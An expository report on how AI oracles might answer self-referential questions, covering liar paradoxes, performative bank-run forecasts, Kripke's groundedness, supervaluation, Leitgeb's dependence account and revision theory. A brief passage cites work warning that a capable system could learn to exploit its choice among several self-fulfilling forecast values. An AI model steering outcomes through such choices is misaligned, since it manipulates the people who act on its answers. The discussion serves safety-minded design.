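# Grounded Answers to Self-Referential Questions Posed to AI Systems

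## Three kinds of self-referential question

A self-referential question is one whose correct answer depends, directly or through other statements, on the answer someone gives to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) notes that many credit the discovery of the underlying puzzle to Eubulides, a Megarian philosopher of the fourth century BC. A logician can leave the puzzle open, but an AI system has to produce some reply to whatever a user types. This matters most for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle influences the world only through its answers, so its designers need to know what it will do when a question is partly about its own answer.

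Consider what such a system could reply to these:

- "Is your answer to this question false?"
- "Will you answer no to this question?"
- "How likely is the bank to fail, given that depositors will read your answer?"

"Is your answer to this question false?" is about truth. If the system answers yes, its reply amounts to "this answer is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. If the system answers no, its reply amounts to "this answer is not false". That reply can be true without contradiction, but it can also be false, because the system would then have wrongly denied giving a false answer, and nothing in the world determines which it is.

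"Will you answer no to this question?" is an output question, which concerns the words that the system will physically produce. "Yes" is wrong because the system has then said yes, and "no" is wrong because it has then said no. The system has no correct yes or no to give, but this isn't a paradox about truth, since anyone can check the transcript afterwards and see that the reply is false. If the question were "Will you answer yes to this question?", both replies would be correct.

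Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, apply output questions to a puzzle by the logician George Boolos about three gods. One god always speaks truly, one always speaks falsely and one answers at random. If the truthful god is asked whether he is about to answer with his own word for "no", he cannot reply truthfully with either word, and in the Raberns' version his head explodes. The lying god can answer, because either word would be a false reply. The question is therefore unanswerable only for a speaker who must be truthful and must also say yes or no. An AI system can decline, which here means giving neither yes nor no and saying that the question has no grounded answer.

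The bank question is a performative question, one about an event whose probability changes when people read the answer and act on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through a case in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers decide on that basis whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability $p$, the probability of a run becomes

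$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

If the system announces 30%, the true figure drops to about 25%. If it announces 70%, the true figure rises to about 72%. Only 10%, 60% and 90% remain accurate after publication. The system could publish 10% or 90% and be right either way, and nothing in the bank's books determines which it should choose.

That formula is an invented illustration, and how strongly real depositors react is an empirical matter. In the classic model, from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), a panic can bring down even a healthy bank, because depositors who would rather leave their money in place withdraw it for fear that the bank will fail. According to *Bank Failures* (2026), though, runs before deposit insurance mostly brought down banks that were already insolvent, partly because many depositors pay little attention.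 If nobody acts on the forecast, $f(p)$ is the same number whatever the system announces, and the question is ordinary forecasting. Software that moves money on its owner's behalf could make depositors far more responsive. EconoTimes reported that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on November 16, 2026, that AI agents could speed up deposit runs. The experts in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) think technical hurdles and inertia make such runs unlikely for now.

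### The liar and the truth-teller

The two replies to "Is your answer to this question false?" correspond to two sentences that logicians usually study separately. One is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is not true. But if it is not true, then it also describes itself correctly, so it is true.

The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true." We can assume without contradiction that it is true, since things would then be as it describes, or that it is false, since things would then not be as it describes.

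A consistent assignment gives every statement in a system the value true or false so that each value agrees with the statement's content. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) distinguishes the liar, which has no consistent assignment, from the truth-teller, which has two. An AI system that answers yes or no to the liar is therefore wrong either way. With the truth-teller, the system cannot be caught in an error, but it has no ground for preferring one answer, so its choice must come from something other than the question.

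An obvious way out of the liar paradox is to allow sentences that are neither true nor false. This works for "This sentence is false" because a sentence that is neither is not false, so no contradiction follows. But "This sentence is not true" remains paradoxical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, just as it describes itself, which would make it true.

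Self-reference can be harmless. "Is this question in English?" refers to itself, and its correct answer is yes whether the system replies yes, replies no or stays silent. Because the correct answer does not depend on the answer given, the question does not count as self-referential under the definition above. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) gives a similar example in which the sentence "Jack is short" is itself named Jack, making it a meaningful and true sentence about itself. "This sentence contains four words" is also harmless, though false. A sentence's length and language, unlike its truth, can be checked before anyone has evaluated the sentence.

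### What Tarski concluded

Both halves of the liar argument rely on the principle that "S is true" holds exactly when S does. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gave the example that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. He required any acceptable definition of truth to imply an equivalence of this kind for every sentence of the language.

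Now let $L$ be the liar sentence.

1. By what $L$ states, $L$ holds exactly when $L$ is not true.
2. By the principle, $L$ is true exactly when $L$ holds.
3. Therefore $L$ is true exactly when $L$ is not true.

Tarski then found that the derivation needs two assumptions. The first is that the language contains names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them and obeys the principle; Tarski called such a language semantically closed. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. Any language that satisfies both is inconsistent. Tarski was unwilling to change the laws of logic, so he gave up semantic closure. On this view, a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a word that applies to exactly the true sentences of that language. Truth for one language must be defined in a second, essentially stronger language that is about the first.

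Banning the phrase "this sentence" would not have prevented the liar paradox. In formal arithmetic, the diagonal lemma shows that for any property the language can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. If the language can express "not true", the lemma produces a liar sentence using only numbers and logical symbols.

Tarski's remedy is hard to adopt for a system that talks with people, because English has a single word "true" and its speakers apply it to English sentences. The word could be split into true₁, true₂ and so on, each applying only to sentences at lower levels, but Kripke objected that speakers do not know which level they need. Someone who says that everything Nixon said about Watergate is false cannot tell in advance how deeply Nixon's remarks nest claims like "he lied when he said that she told the truth". Kripke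 also stressed that Tarski had proved a theorem, not imposed a ban. The theorem covers classical languages, in which every predicate either applies or fails to apply to each thing. It does not cover languages whose truth predicate is undefined for some sentences, and Kripke's own construction starts with such a predicate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paradoxes still have no generally accepted solution, so designers have to decide what an AI system should reply without one.

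### Dependency graphs and fixed points

A dependency graph makes it easier to see where a question goes wrong. Each dot represents a statement, and an arrow runs from one dot to another when working out the first statement's truth value requires the second's. Suppose Max says "Agnes' claim is true" and Agnes says "It rained in Oslo yesterday." The graph has one arrow, from Max's statement to Agnes'. No arrow leaves Agnes' statement because its truth depends only on the weather. The weather therefore determines the truth value of Agnes' statement, and Max's statement has the same value.

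If Agnes instead says "Max's claim is true", her arrow points back at Max and the chain becomes a loop. Both claims can be true or both false, so together they form a two-person truth-teller. If she says "Max's claim is not true", as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the pair has no consistent assignment. The dots and arrows are the same in both cases, so a loop is a reason to look closely, but the diagram doesn't show which failure to expect, or whether there is one. "Either this sentence is true or it is not true" also has a loop, but exactly one value fits it, because if the sentence is not true, its second half holds, which makes the whole sentence true.

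If a finite set of statements has no loop of reference, their truth values can be worked out from the bottom up, starting with the statements that don't depend on any others. This can fail for infinite sets. The philosopher Stephen Yablo found a paradox in an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. The list has no loop because each sentence refers only to later ones.

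A fixed point of a rule is a guess that the rule returns unchanged. For statements, the guess is a set of truth values, and the rule re-evaluates every statement using those values. The fixed points are the consistent assignments. The liar has no fixed point, because "true" turns into "false" and "false" turns into "true". For the truth-teller, both guesses are fixed points.

The same test works on the other questions. For "Will you answer no to this question?", the guess is the system's reply and the rule returns the reply that would have been correct. That is always the opposite of the guess, so neither reply is correct. For the bank, the guess is the announced probability and a fixed point is a value with $f(p) = p$, which gives 10%, 60% and 90%. The graph has a loop here too, though it passes through events outside the system. The right answer depends on the bank's prospects, which depend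 on what depositors do, which in turn depends on the answer. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the danger lies in the choice among several such values, since a capable system could learn to use that choice.

### The proposal

Some statements get their value by a route that comes to an end, and others only by a route that leads back to themselves. Kripke called a sentence grounded if tracing what it depends on eventually reaches sentences that do not mention truth and that settle it; otherwise the sentence is ungrounded. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, offers a homely parallel from Webster's dictionary of 1828, which explains "regain" by "recover" and "recover" by "regain". A reader who knows neither word can turn the pages forever. Somebody has to step outside the dictionary and point at something. (In work on search-assisted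 chatbots "groundedness" has an unrelated meaning, namely that a reader can trace each claim in an output to a reliable source, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines it.)

This suggests a rule that AI systems should answer a question when something other than their answer determines which answer is correct, and decline otherwise. Under this rule, a system would answer "Is this question in English?" but decline "Is your answer to this question false?" and "Will you answer no to this question?" It would also decline the bank question whenever depositors would react to the reply. That is a real drawback, because people mostly ask for forecasts in order to act on them. The benefit should be protection from paradox and from some forms of manipulation, including questions designed so that the system can answer correctly only by taking a particular action.

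A list of forbidden phrases could not screen out every paradoxical statement, because whether a statement is paradoxical can depend on what other people have said. Kripke imagined a man named Jones who says "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false", an ordinary remark that we would check by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose that one of those assertions is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", that the rest are evenly divided between true and false, and that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false, even if neither man has noticed.

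A chatbot can face the same situation. A user might ask, "Are most of your answers in this conversation false?", after the system has given four answers. If three of the four were right, the correct reply is no, because at most two of the five answers can be false. If two were right and two wrong, the fifth answer decides whether most are false, so the question amounts to "Is your answer to this question false?" The wording is the same in both cases, so a system that follows the rule has to know how many of its earlier answers were right.

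The rule also needs a more precise account of when something else settles a value. The sentence "Either this sentence is true or it is not true" depends only on itself, but checking both possibilities shows that it has a single consistent value. Whether a system may answer "true" depends on whether such a check counts as settling the value, and Kripke's formal construction gives one exact answer.

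## Kripke's least fixed point and which questions have a grounded answer

Kripke introduces groundedness by imagining someone who is learning the word "true". The learner is told to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert it, and to deny that it is true exactly when they would deny it. At first this helps only with sentences such as "Snow is white", because the learner does not yet understand sentences that contain "true". Suppose "Snow is white" appeared in the *New York Daily News* of October 7, 1971. Once the learner has called it true, they can assert "Some sentence in that day's *Daily News* is true", and then call that sentence true as well. The grounded sentences are those that eventually get a truth value in this way. The philosopher Hans Herzberger had already used the word "grounded" in print in 1970, and Kripke gave it a mathematical definition.

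### The construction

The formal version begins with a language that has no word for truth and in which every sentence is true or false. It then adds a predicate "true" that can apply to any sentence, including sentences that contain "true". Two sets define the predicate at each stage. The extension $T^+$ contains the sentences that count as true so far, and the anti-extension $T^-$ contains those that count as false so far. No sentence is in both sets, but a sentence may be in neither, and then the claim that it is true has no truth value yet. Both sets start empty.

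Sentences built from "not", "or" and "and" follow strong Kleene logic, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. The other two work like this:

| P | Q | P or Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| true | unknown | true | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | unknown | false |
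| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A compound sentence gets a truth value as soon as its known parts determine one. "Some" behaves like a long "or" and "every" like a long "and", so "Everything Max said is true" becomes false once one of his statements is false, regardless of the others. "Unknown" marks a sentence that has no truth value, or none yet, and Kripke insists that it is not a third truth value.

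The re-evaluation step takes the current pair of sets, works out every sentence of the language by these rules, and collects the results in a new pair:

$$J(T^+, T^-) = (\text{sentences that come out true},\ \text{sentences that come out false}).$$

The procedure applies $J$ repeatedly until nothing changes. At this fixed point, "S is true" has the same status as S for every sentence S. The language then contains its own truth predicate, which Tarski had proved impossible only for languages without truth-value gaps.

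### Five statements, round by round

Consider this system:

- A: "2+2=4"
- B: "A is true"
- C: "C is false"
- D: "B is true or C is true"
- E: "E is true"

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unknown | true | true | true | true |
| B | unknown | unknown | true | true | true |
| C | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| D | unknown | unknown | unknown | true | true |
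| E | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Round 1 settles only A, which does not mention truth. Round 2 uses the new entry for A to settle B. In round 3 the first half of D is true, which makes D true although its second half is still unknown. Round 4 gives the same result as round 3, so the procedure has reached a fixed point. A, B and D are grounded, and C and E are not.

The result for C would be the same if it read "C is not true", because the negation of an unknown sentence is also unknown. The construction therefore avoids the argument that if C is neither true nor false, then it is not true, and since that is what C says, C is true after all. Kripke's learner may deny that C is true only once the learner may deny C, which never happens. One objection is that no one can then truthfully say in this language that the liar is not true, but that objection belongs with the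 rule for replying.

D is true even though it mentions a liar sentence, so a system that refused every question containing a liar sentence would refuse too much. Kripke gives the example of "Snow is white" joined to a liar sentence with "or", which is true. This is possible because he treats the liar as a meaningful sentence that fails to make a statement. If it were meaningless, any sentence containing it would be meaningless too.

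Loops can also be harmless. Suppose Richard Nixon's former counsel, John Dean, says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each remark covers the other, but if Dean has made at least one other statement about Watergate that was true, Nixon's remark is false, whatever the value of Dean's remark about Nixon. If all of Nixon's other utterances about Watergate were also false, Dean's remark is then true. Tarski's numbered levels rule out such a pair of remarks, because each would have to be on a higher level than the other. In Kripke's construction, a sentence's level is the stage at which it first gets a value, and that depends on what Dean and Nixon said.

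The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of the chatbot asked whether most of its answers are false. If three of its first four answers are right, "most are false" becomes false while the fifth answer is still unknown. If two are right and two are wrong, "most are false" never gets a value.

### Why the procedure never takes a value back

In the table of rounds, no entry ever changes from true or false to something else. This holds for every system of statements. Take any row of the strong Kleene table with a definite result and replace an "unknown" among the parts with "true" or "false". The result stays the same. "True or unknown" is true, for instance, and so are "true or true" and "true or false". It follows that if one pair of sets contains another, so that $T^+ \subseteq U^+$ and $T^- \subseteq U^-$, then every sentence with a value under the smaller pair keeps it under the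 larger one:

$$J(T^+, T^-) \subseteq J(U^+, U^-),$$

where $\subseteq$ between pairs means containment in both sets. This property is called monotonicity.

A rule that treated unknown sentences as untrue would lack this property. Round 1 would make "C is not true" true because nothing yet supports C, and round 2 would make it false. The value would flip forever, as in the revision sequences of the next section.

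The empty pair is contained in every pair, so it is contained in the result of round 1. Applying $J$ to both shows that the result of round 1 is contained in the result of round 2, then round 2 in round 3, and so on. The sets therefore never shrink, and they must eventually stop growing because the language would run out of sentences to add.

In an infinite language, the growth may continue past all the finite rounds. An example is an endless list that starts with "Snow is white" and in which each later sentence says that the one before it is true. Each later sentence gets its value one round after the one before it, so "Every sentence on the list is true" gets no value in any finite round. Kripke pools the results of all the finite rounds into a new stage and continues from there.

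The same argument shows that the fixed point is the least one. Let $F$ be any fixed point. The empty pair is contained in $F$, so $J$ of the empty pair is contained in $J(F)$, which equals $F$. Every later stage is contained in $F$ for the same reason. A grounded sentence therefore has the same truth value at every fixed point, so an AI system that gives a grounded answer never picks one of several self-consistent values, which is where Heitzig saw the danger.

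### Ungrounded is not the same as paradoxical

The least fixed point gives C and E the same status, although C is a liar and E a truth-teller. The difference appears when the procedure starts from somewhere else. If it starts with E in the extension, E comes out true in every round, and the procedure stops at a fixed point where A, B, D and E are true. If E starts in the anti-extension, it stays false. C has no such option, because re-evaluation reverses whichever value it starts with. The five statements thus have exactly three fixed points, one each for E unknown, true and false, and C is unknown at all of them. (With only true and false allowed, as in the previous section's test, the liar had no fixed point at all.)

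Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value at any fixed point. C is paradoxical. E is ungrounded but not paradoxical, and choosing either truth value for it would be arbitrary.

Castaldo (2021) stresses in *Fixed-point models for paradoxical predicates* that no single fixed point shows this difference. At the least fixed point, C and E are both blank, and at a fixed point where E is true, E looks just like an ordinary truth. Only the whole collection of fixed points distinguishes C from E. A system that declines both questions needs this distinction only to explain why it declines, since "neither answer would be right" is a different explanation from "either answer would be right".

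For some ungrounded sentences, the choice between true and false is not arbitrary. Let G be the sentence "G is true or G is not true". As explained in the previous section, only the value true fits G. Both halves of G are unknown in round 1, so G is unknown and stays unknown in later rounds, even though it is true at some fixed points and false at none.

Kripke's notion of an intrinsic value covers this case. A fixed point is intrinsic if it never gives a sentence a value that conflicts with the sentence's value at another fixed point, and a sentence has an intrinsic value if some intrinsic fixed point gives it one. G is intrinsically true. The sentence "E is true or E is not true" is also true at some fixed points and false at none, but it has no intrinsic value, as Walsh (2024) points out in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*. A fixed point can make it true only by giving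 E a value, and another fixed point gives E the opposite value.

The largest intrinsic fixed point assigns as many truth values as possible without any arbitrary choice. An AI system could use it in place of the least fixed point and answer "yes" when asked whether G is true. This answer would be neither contradictory nor arbitrary, but nothing outside G supports it, since G is true only on the assumption that it has a truth value. The system would also have to compare fixed points instead of working upward from facts. In this report's terminology, G is ungrounded, and a system that strictly follows the proposed rule would decline to answer the question.

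### What counts as grounded depends on the logic

Kripke's construction works with any monotone scheme, and strong Kleene logic is one of several. He declined to recommend one, and he doubted whether there is a fact about which scheme English follows.

Supervaluation, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised, instead considers every way of filling the gaps. Each such completion puts every unsettled sentence into either the extension or the anti-extension. A sentence is true if ordinary two-valued logic makes it true on every completion, and false if it is false on every one. G is then true in round 1, because each completion makes one of its halves true. "C is true or C is not true" is also true in round 1, although neither half ever is. C and E remain ungrounded, since each is true on some completions and false on others.

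The result also depends on which completions the scheme admits. Kripke's own example of an intrinsically true sentence, "Either this sentence or its negation is true," differs slightly from G. Plain supervaluation leaves Kripke's sentence unknown, because some completions put both it and its negation into the anti-extension. The sentence is true in round 1 if the scheme admits only completions in which the true sentences form a maximal consistent set, which contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation.

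Weak Kleene logic, by contrast, makes a compound unknown whenever any part of it is unknown, so D is ungrounded. This would be a poor choice for a chatbot, because a user could make any yes-or-no question unanswerable by adding "or C is true" to it. The drawback of supervaluation is that it lets the system say that one of two things is true in cases where it could never say which. Strong Kleene logic avoids this and gives D a value, but the system must decline to answer G.

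### Leitgeb's account: what a sentence depends on

The definition so far assigns truth values and then calls a sentence grounded if it received one. Leitgeb (2005), in *What Truth Depends On*, reverses the order. He first defines which sentences depend only on non-semantic facts (facts that do not involve truth) and then assigns truth values to those sentences. He aimed to find the sentences for which Tarski's principle ("S is true" holds exactly when S does) can be applied without contradiction, while keeping two-valued logic.

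His central definition concerns a sentence $\varphi$ and a set of sentences $\Phi$. Write $\mathrm{Val}_{\Psi}(\varphi)$ for the value that $\varphi$ has in two-valued logic if "true" applies to exactly the sentences in $\Psi$. Then $\varphi$ depends on $\Phi$ if, for all sets $\Psi_1$ and $\Psi_2$,

$$\mathrm{Val}_{\Psi_1}(\varphi) \neq \mathrm{Val}_{\Psi_2}(\varphi) \;\Rightarrow\; \Psi_1 \cap \Phi \neq \Psi_2 \cap \Phi.$$

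In words, the value of $\varphi$ can change only if there is a change in which members of $\Phi$ count as true. "2+2=4" depends on the empty set, because its value is the same whatever "true" applies to. B depends on the set containing only A, C on the set containing only C, and E on the set containing only E.

The grounded sentences then come in layers. The first layer contains the sentences that depend on the empty set, the second contains those that depend on the first layer, and so on. Since this step is monotone too, the layers grow to a least fixed point. C and E never enter any layer, and neither do the sentences of Yablo's endless list, which a search for loops would miss.

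G enters in the first layer, because its two halves exhaust the possibilities and its value is therefore the same whatever "true" applies to. Leitgeb agrees with supervaluation about G, but he disagrees with both supervaluation and strong Kleene logic about D. On his definition D is ungrounded, because its value can change with the status of C, so any set that D depends on must contain C, which is ungrounded. B's truth doesn't help, because the definition also considers cases in which "true" doesn't apply to B. By contrast, "2+2=4 or C is true" is grounded, since its first half contains no truth predicate and holds in every case.

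| Sentence | Weak Kleene | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation | Leitgeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: "A is true" | true | true | true | true |
| D: "B is true or C is true" | ungrounded | true | true | ungrounded |
| G: "G is true or G is not true" | ungrounded | ungrounded | true | true |
| "Every sentence is true" | ungrounded | false | false | ungrounded |

The last row is a problem for Leitgeb's account. "Every sentence is true" is false in strong Kleene logic because one false sentence, such as "2+2=5", is enough to refute it. But it depends on every sentence of the language, including itself, so for Leitgeb it is ungrounded. Bonnay and van Vugt (2015), in *Groundedness, truth and dependence*, analyze why the two approaches disagree about which sentences are grounded and establish an equivalence between them. One way to remove the mismatch over D is to compare only cases that respect the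 values already settled. B is then true in all of them and D comes out true, but the definition becomes a form of supervaluation.

### How much work it takes

The strong Kleene procedure takes little computation for a finite system. If a round settles nothing new, the next round has the same input and produces the same output, so the procedure is finished. Every earlier round must therefore settle at least one more statement, so $n$ statements need at most $n$ rounds, plus perhaps one to confirm that nothing changes. The five statements above needed three rounds. A chain in which each statement says that the previous one is true needs all $n$. The bound covers only the reasoning about truth, not the work of checking facts such as whether it rained in Oslo.

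Supervaluation has the same limit on rounds, but each round takes more work. If $k$ statements are unsettled, there are $2^k$ ways to make each one true or false, and a statement that mentions many of the unsettled ones may need to be checked against every combination.

Telling paradoxical statements from merely ungrounded ones is also harder than finding the least fixed point. Let $F$ be a formula that combines truth-tellers $E_1, \dots, E_k$ with "and", "or" and "not", and let H be "C is true or $F$". C has no truth value at any fixed point, so H has one only where $F$ is true. H is therefore paradoxical exactly when no assignment of true and false to the truth-tellers makes $F$ true. Deciding whether some assignment makes $F$ true is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A proposed assignment is easy to check, but there are $2^k$ possible assignments.

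In the language of arithmetic, where numbers can stand for sentences, no algorithm can decide which sentences are grounded. For any statement S of arithmetic, the sentence "S or C is true", which has the same structure as D, is grounded exactly when S is true, because a false S leaves the compound unknown. An algorithm for groundedness would therefore also decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic, which no algorithm can do.

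John Burgess showed that the least fixed points for strong Kleene logic and for certain supervaluation schemes are $\Pi^1_1$-complete, according to *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth* (Speranski, 2017). A set of numbers is $\Pi^1_1$ if it can be defined by a formula that begins "for every set $X$ of numbers, …" and otherwise quantifies only over numbers. The least fixed point fits this form because a sentence is true there exactly when it is true in every pair of sets that the re-evaluation step cannot enlarge. "Complete" means that, for any other $\Pi^1_1$ set, a computer program can convert questions about membership in that set into questions about membership in the least fixed point. Therefore, even a program that could look up the truth value of any sentence of arithmetic could not decide which sentences are true at the least fixed point.

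Kripke stated in 1975 that the sets definable at the strong Kleene least fixed point of arithmetic are exactly the $\Pi^1_1$ sets. The number of stages needed to reach it is $\omega_1^{CK}$, the first infinite ordinal too large for any computer program to describe. Changing the definition of groundedness does little to reduce this complexity. The logician Philip Welch proved that Leitgeb's grounded set is also $\Pi^1_1$-complete, and for both Leitgeb's account and supervaluation, single stages beyond the trivial ones are $\Pi^1_1$-hard, that is, at least as difficult as any $\Pi^1_1$ set. With strong Kleene logic, each stage before the last is simpler. For weak Kleene logic, the complexity depends on how one assigns numbers to sentences. Other ways of defining truth in arithmetic can produce more complex sets. Those that Burgess surveyed, as Kremer summarizes them, range up to $\Pi^1_2$ or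 $\Sigma^1_2$, one level higher.

A conversation normally contains a finite number of statements, so the simple bound on the number of rounds applies. When a question ranges over infinitely many sentences, a system can still run as many rounds as it has time for. Because the process is monotonic, further rounds might answer more questions but would not overturn an answer already given. Stopping early is therefore safe as long as the system treats unsettled statements as unknown rather than false.

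## Revision theory and what it says about the same questions

Kripke's procedure starts with no truth values and assigns one to a sentence only when the values already assigned determine it. In 1982, Anil Gupta, Hans Herzberger and Nuel Belnap published a procedure that starts with a guess about every sentence. It evaluates all the sentences by ordinary two-valued logic as if the guess were right, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. Gupta and Belnap gave this approach, called revision theory, its standard form in a 1993 book. *Truth and Circular Definitions* points out that Gupta and Belnap keep both self-reference and standard logic, whereas Tarski and Kripke each gave up one of the two.

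### Truth as a circular concept

In *Reply to Robert Koons*, Gupta and Belnap (1994) defend the main thesis of their book, that truth is a circular concept. A circular definition uses the word it defines. Suppose a club's rules define a member as anyone who founded the club or was invited by a member. Whatever we first guess about who belongs, applying the rule once makes the founders members, and applying it again adds the people they invited. But if Pat and Sam aren't founders and were invited only by each other, the guess that both are members survives every application of the rule, and so does the guess that neither is. The definition still has meaning, although it settles membership for some people and not for others.

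Gupta and Belnap treat each instance of Tarski's principle, such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", as one clause in a circular definition of "true". They read "if and only if" as an instruction for revising a guess about which sentences are true, not as a claim that the two sides have the same truth value. The theory can therefore accept "the liar is true if and only if the liar is not true" without contradiction.

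A hypothesis $h$ assigns true or false to every sentence. The revision rule $\tau$ turns it into a new hypothesis:

$$\tau(h)(S) = \mathrm{Val}_h(S),$$

where $\mathrm{Val}_h(S)$ is the value of $S$ in two-valued logic if "true" applies to exactly the sentences that $h$ makes true. Applying the rule again and again produces a revision sequence.

| Sentence | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
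| Liar | true | false | true | false |
| Liar | false | true | false | true |
| Truth-teller | true | true | true | true |
| Truth-teller | false | false | false | false |
| "This sentence is true or it is not true" | true | true | true | true |
| "This sentence is true or it is not true" | false | true | true | true |

Under revision, the liar sentence alternates between true and false forever, and the truth-teller keeps whatever value it started with. "This sentence is true or it is not true" is true after one round of revision, whichever value it started with, although strong Kleene logic leaves it unknown.

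The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives an example with three statements. Suppose Max says "Agnes' claim is true or Tom's claim is true", Agnes says "Max's claim is true", and Tom says "Max's claim is not true". If Max's claim is true, then Agnes' is true, and if it is not, then Tom's is true. Either way, one of their claims is true, so Max's claim is true. Revision reaches this conclusion within three rounds, whatever truth values it starts with, whereas most versions of Kripke's approach give none of the three claims a truth value.

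### Limit stages and the systems S* and S#

A finite set of statements has finitely many possible assignments, so every revision sequence eventually repeats. In an infinite language, the sequence may have to continue past all the finite rounds, as Kripke's construction does. At such a limit stage, a sentence that has settled keeps its value, but one that is still changing has no last value to carry over. Among the theory's founders, Herzberger made such a sentence false, while Gupta at first returned it to its starting value. Gupta and Belnap's book allows either value, so one starting guess can lead to many revision sequences.

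A sentence is stably true in a sequence if it is true at every stage from some point on. It is nearly stably true if, from some point on, it fails only for a finite number of rounds immediately after each limit stage, if at all. The system S* accepts the sentences that are stably true in every revision sequence, and S# accepts those that are nearly stably true in every one. Both systems cover circular definitions in general, and their counterparts for truth are T* and T#.

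An endless list of sentences shows the difference:

1. "Some sentence on this list is not true."
2. "Sentence 1 is true."
3. "Sentence 2 is true."

and so on. If all of them start as false, sentence 1 becomes true in round 1, sentence 2 in round 2, and so on down the list. At the first limit stage, every sentence is true. In the next round sentence 1 is false, because no sentence on the list is untrue any more. One round later, sentence 1 is true again and sentence 2 is false, and the error then moves down the list. T# accepts sentence 1 because its failures are brief, and T* does not.

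T# also preserves useful laws, such as the law that a sentence's negation is true exactly when the sentence is not true. This law can fail in T* because a limit stage may make both the liar and its negation false, and only the next round corrects the mismatch. However, T# includes every sentence on the list, even the one stating that they are not all true. Logicians call this ω-inconsistency. No finite set of sentences from the list leads to a contradiction, but the sentences cannot all be true together.

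*Development Processes* (2025) identifies ω-inconsistency as the main philosophical drawback of FS, a set of axioms for truth closely tied to revision theory. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) argues, however, that for any particular application of FS, a finite number of revisions yields an adequate model with the ordinary natural numbers. That should be enough for a conversation, which contains finitely many statements. Gupta and Belnap did not choose between T* and T#.

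### Three statements with one consistent assignment

Revision can also fail to find a solution that exists. Bae gives an example with three statements, here attributed to Ann, Ben and Cleo:

- Ann: "Ben's statement is true."
- Ben: "Cleo's statement is false."
- Cleo: "Ann's statement is false and Ben's statement is true."

Ann's statement must have the same value as Ben's. Cleo's statement requires them to differ, so it is false. Ben's statement is therefore true, and so is Ann's. No other assignment is consistent.

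Kripke's construction leaves all three unknown. Ann's statement waits for Ben's, Ben's for Cleo's, and Cleo's for Ann's or Ben's, so round 1 settles nothing and neither does any later round. Synchronous revision, which re-evaluates all three at once, behaves as follows (T and F stand for true and false, in the order Ann, Ben, Cleo):

| Current guess | Next guess |
|---|---|
| TTF | TTF |
| FFT | FFF |
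| FTT | TFT |
| TFT | FFF |
| FFF | FTF |
| FTF | TTT |
| TTT | TFF |
| TFF | FTF |

The consistent assignment TTF leads to itself. The other seven starts all end in the cycle FTF, TTT, TFF, in which every statement keeps changing. Nothing pulls the sequence toward the solution, so it has to start there. (The bank forecast of 60% has the same weakness. A system that kept replacing its forecast with the probability that would result from announcing it would drift away from 60% unless it started exactly there.)

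Limit stages do not reliably break the cycle. Herzberger's rule resets all three statements to false and Gupta's early rule restores the starting guess, so the cycle resumes. The later, liberal rule permits a jump to TTF, where the sequence stays, but also permits sequences that never make that jump. So neither T* nor T# accepts Ann's statement.

Kripke's framework contains the solution, though not at the least fixed point. These statements have only two fixed points in strong Kleene logic, one where all three are unknown and one where they are true, true and false (TTF). The TTF values don't conflict with the other fixed point, so they are intrinsic in Kripke's sense.

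### Gupta and Belnap's case against fixed points

One of Gupta and Belnap's objections is that the meanings of ordinary words and the facts should determine how "true" behaves, but Kripke's theory allows fixed points where the truth-teller is true, false or neither. A defender can answer that one fixed point, such as the least, is the correct one. *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth* (Kremer and Rivello, 2023) reports Michael Kremer's objection to this answer. On Kripke's conception, the rule that Kripke's imagined learner follows is the whole content of "true". Every fixed point satisfies that rule, so singling one out adds something to it. Kripke endorsed this reading in correspondence. The objection matters less to a developer, who can adopt the least fixed point as a policy for answering without claiming that it captures the meaning of "true".

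Gupta and Belnap also object that Kripke's theorem depends on a weak language. If the language has both the strong Kleene "not" and a stronger "not" that turns unknown into true, a liar sentence built with the stronger "not" has no stable status, since unknown leads to true, true to false and false to true. They think that the liar built with the weaker "not" "ceases to be intuitively paradoxical", and that Kripke's theory therefore avoids the real problem. Revision theory can at least describe the stronger liar, which alternates between true and false. But it has a similar difficulty with "This sentence is not stably true" if the language can express stability.

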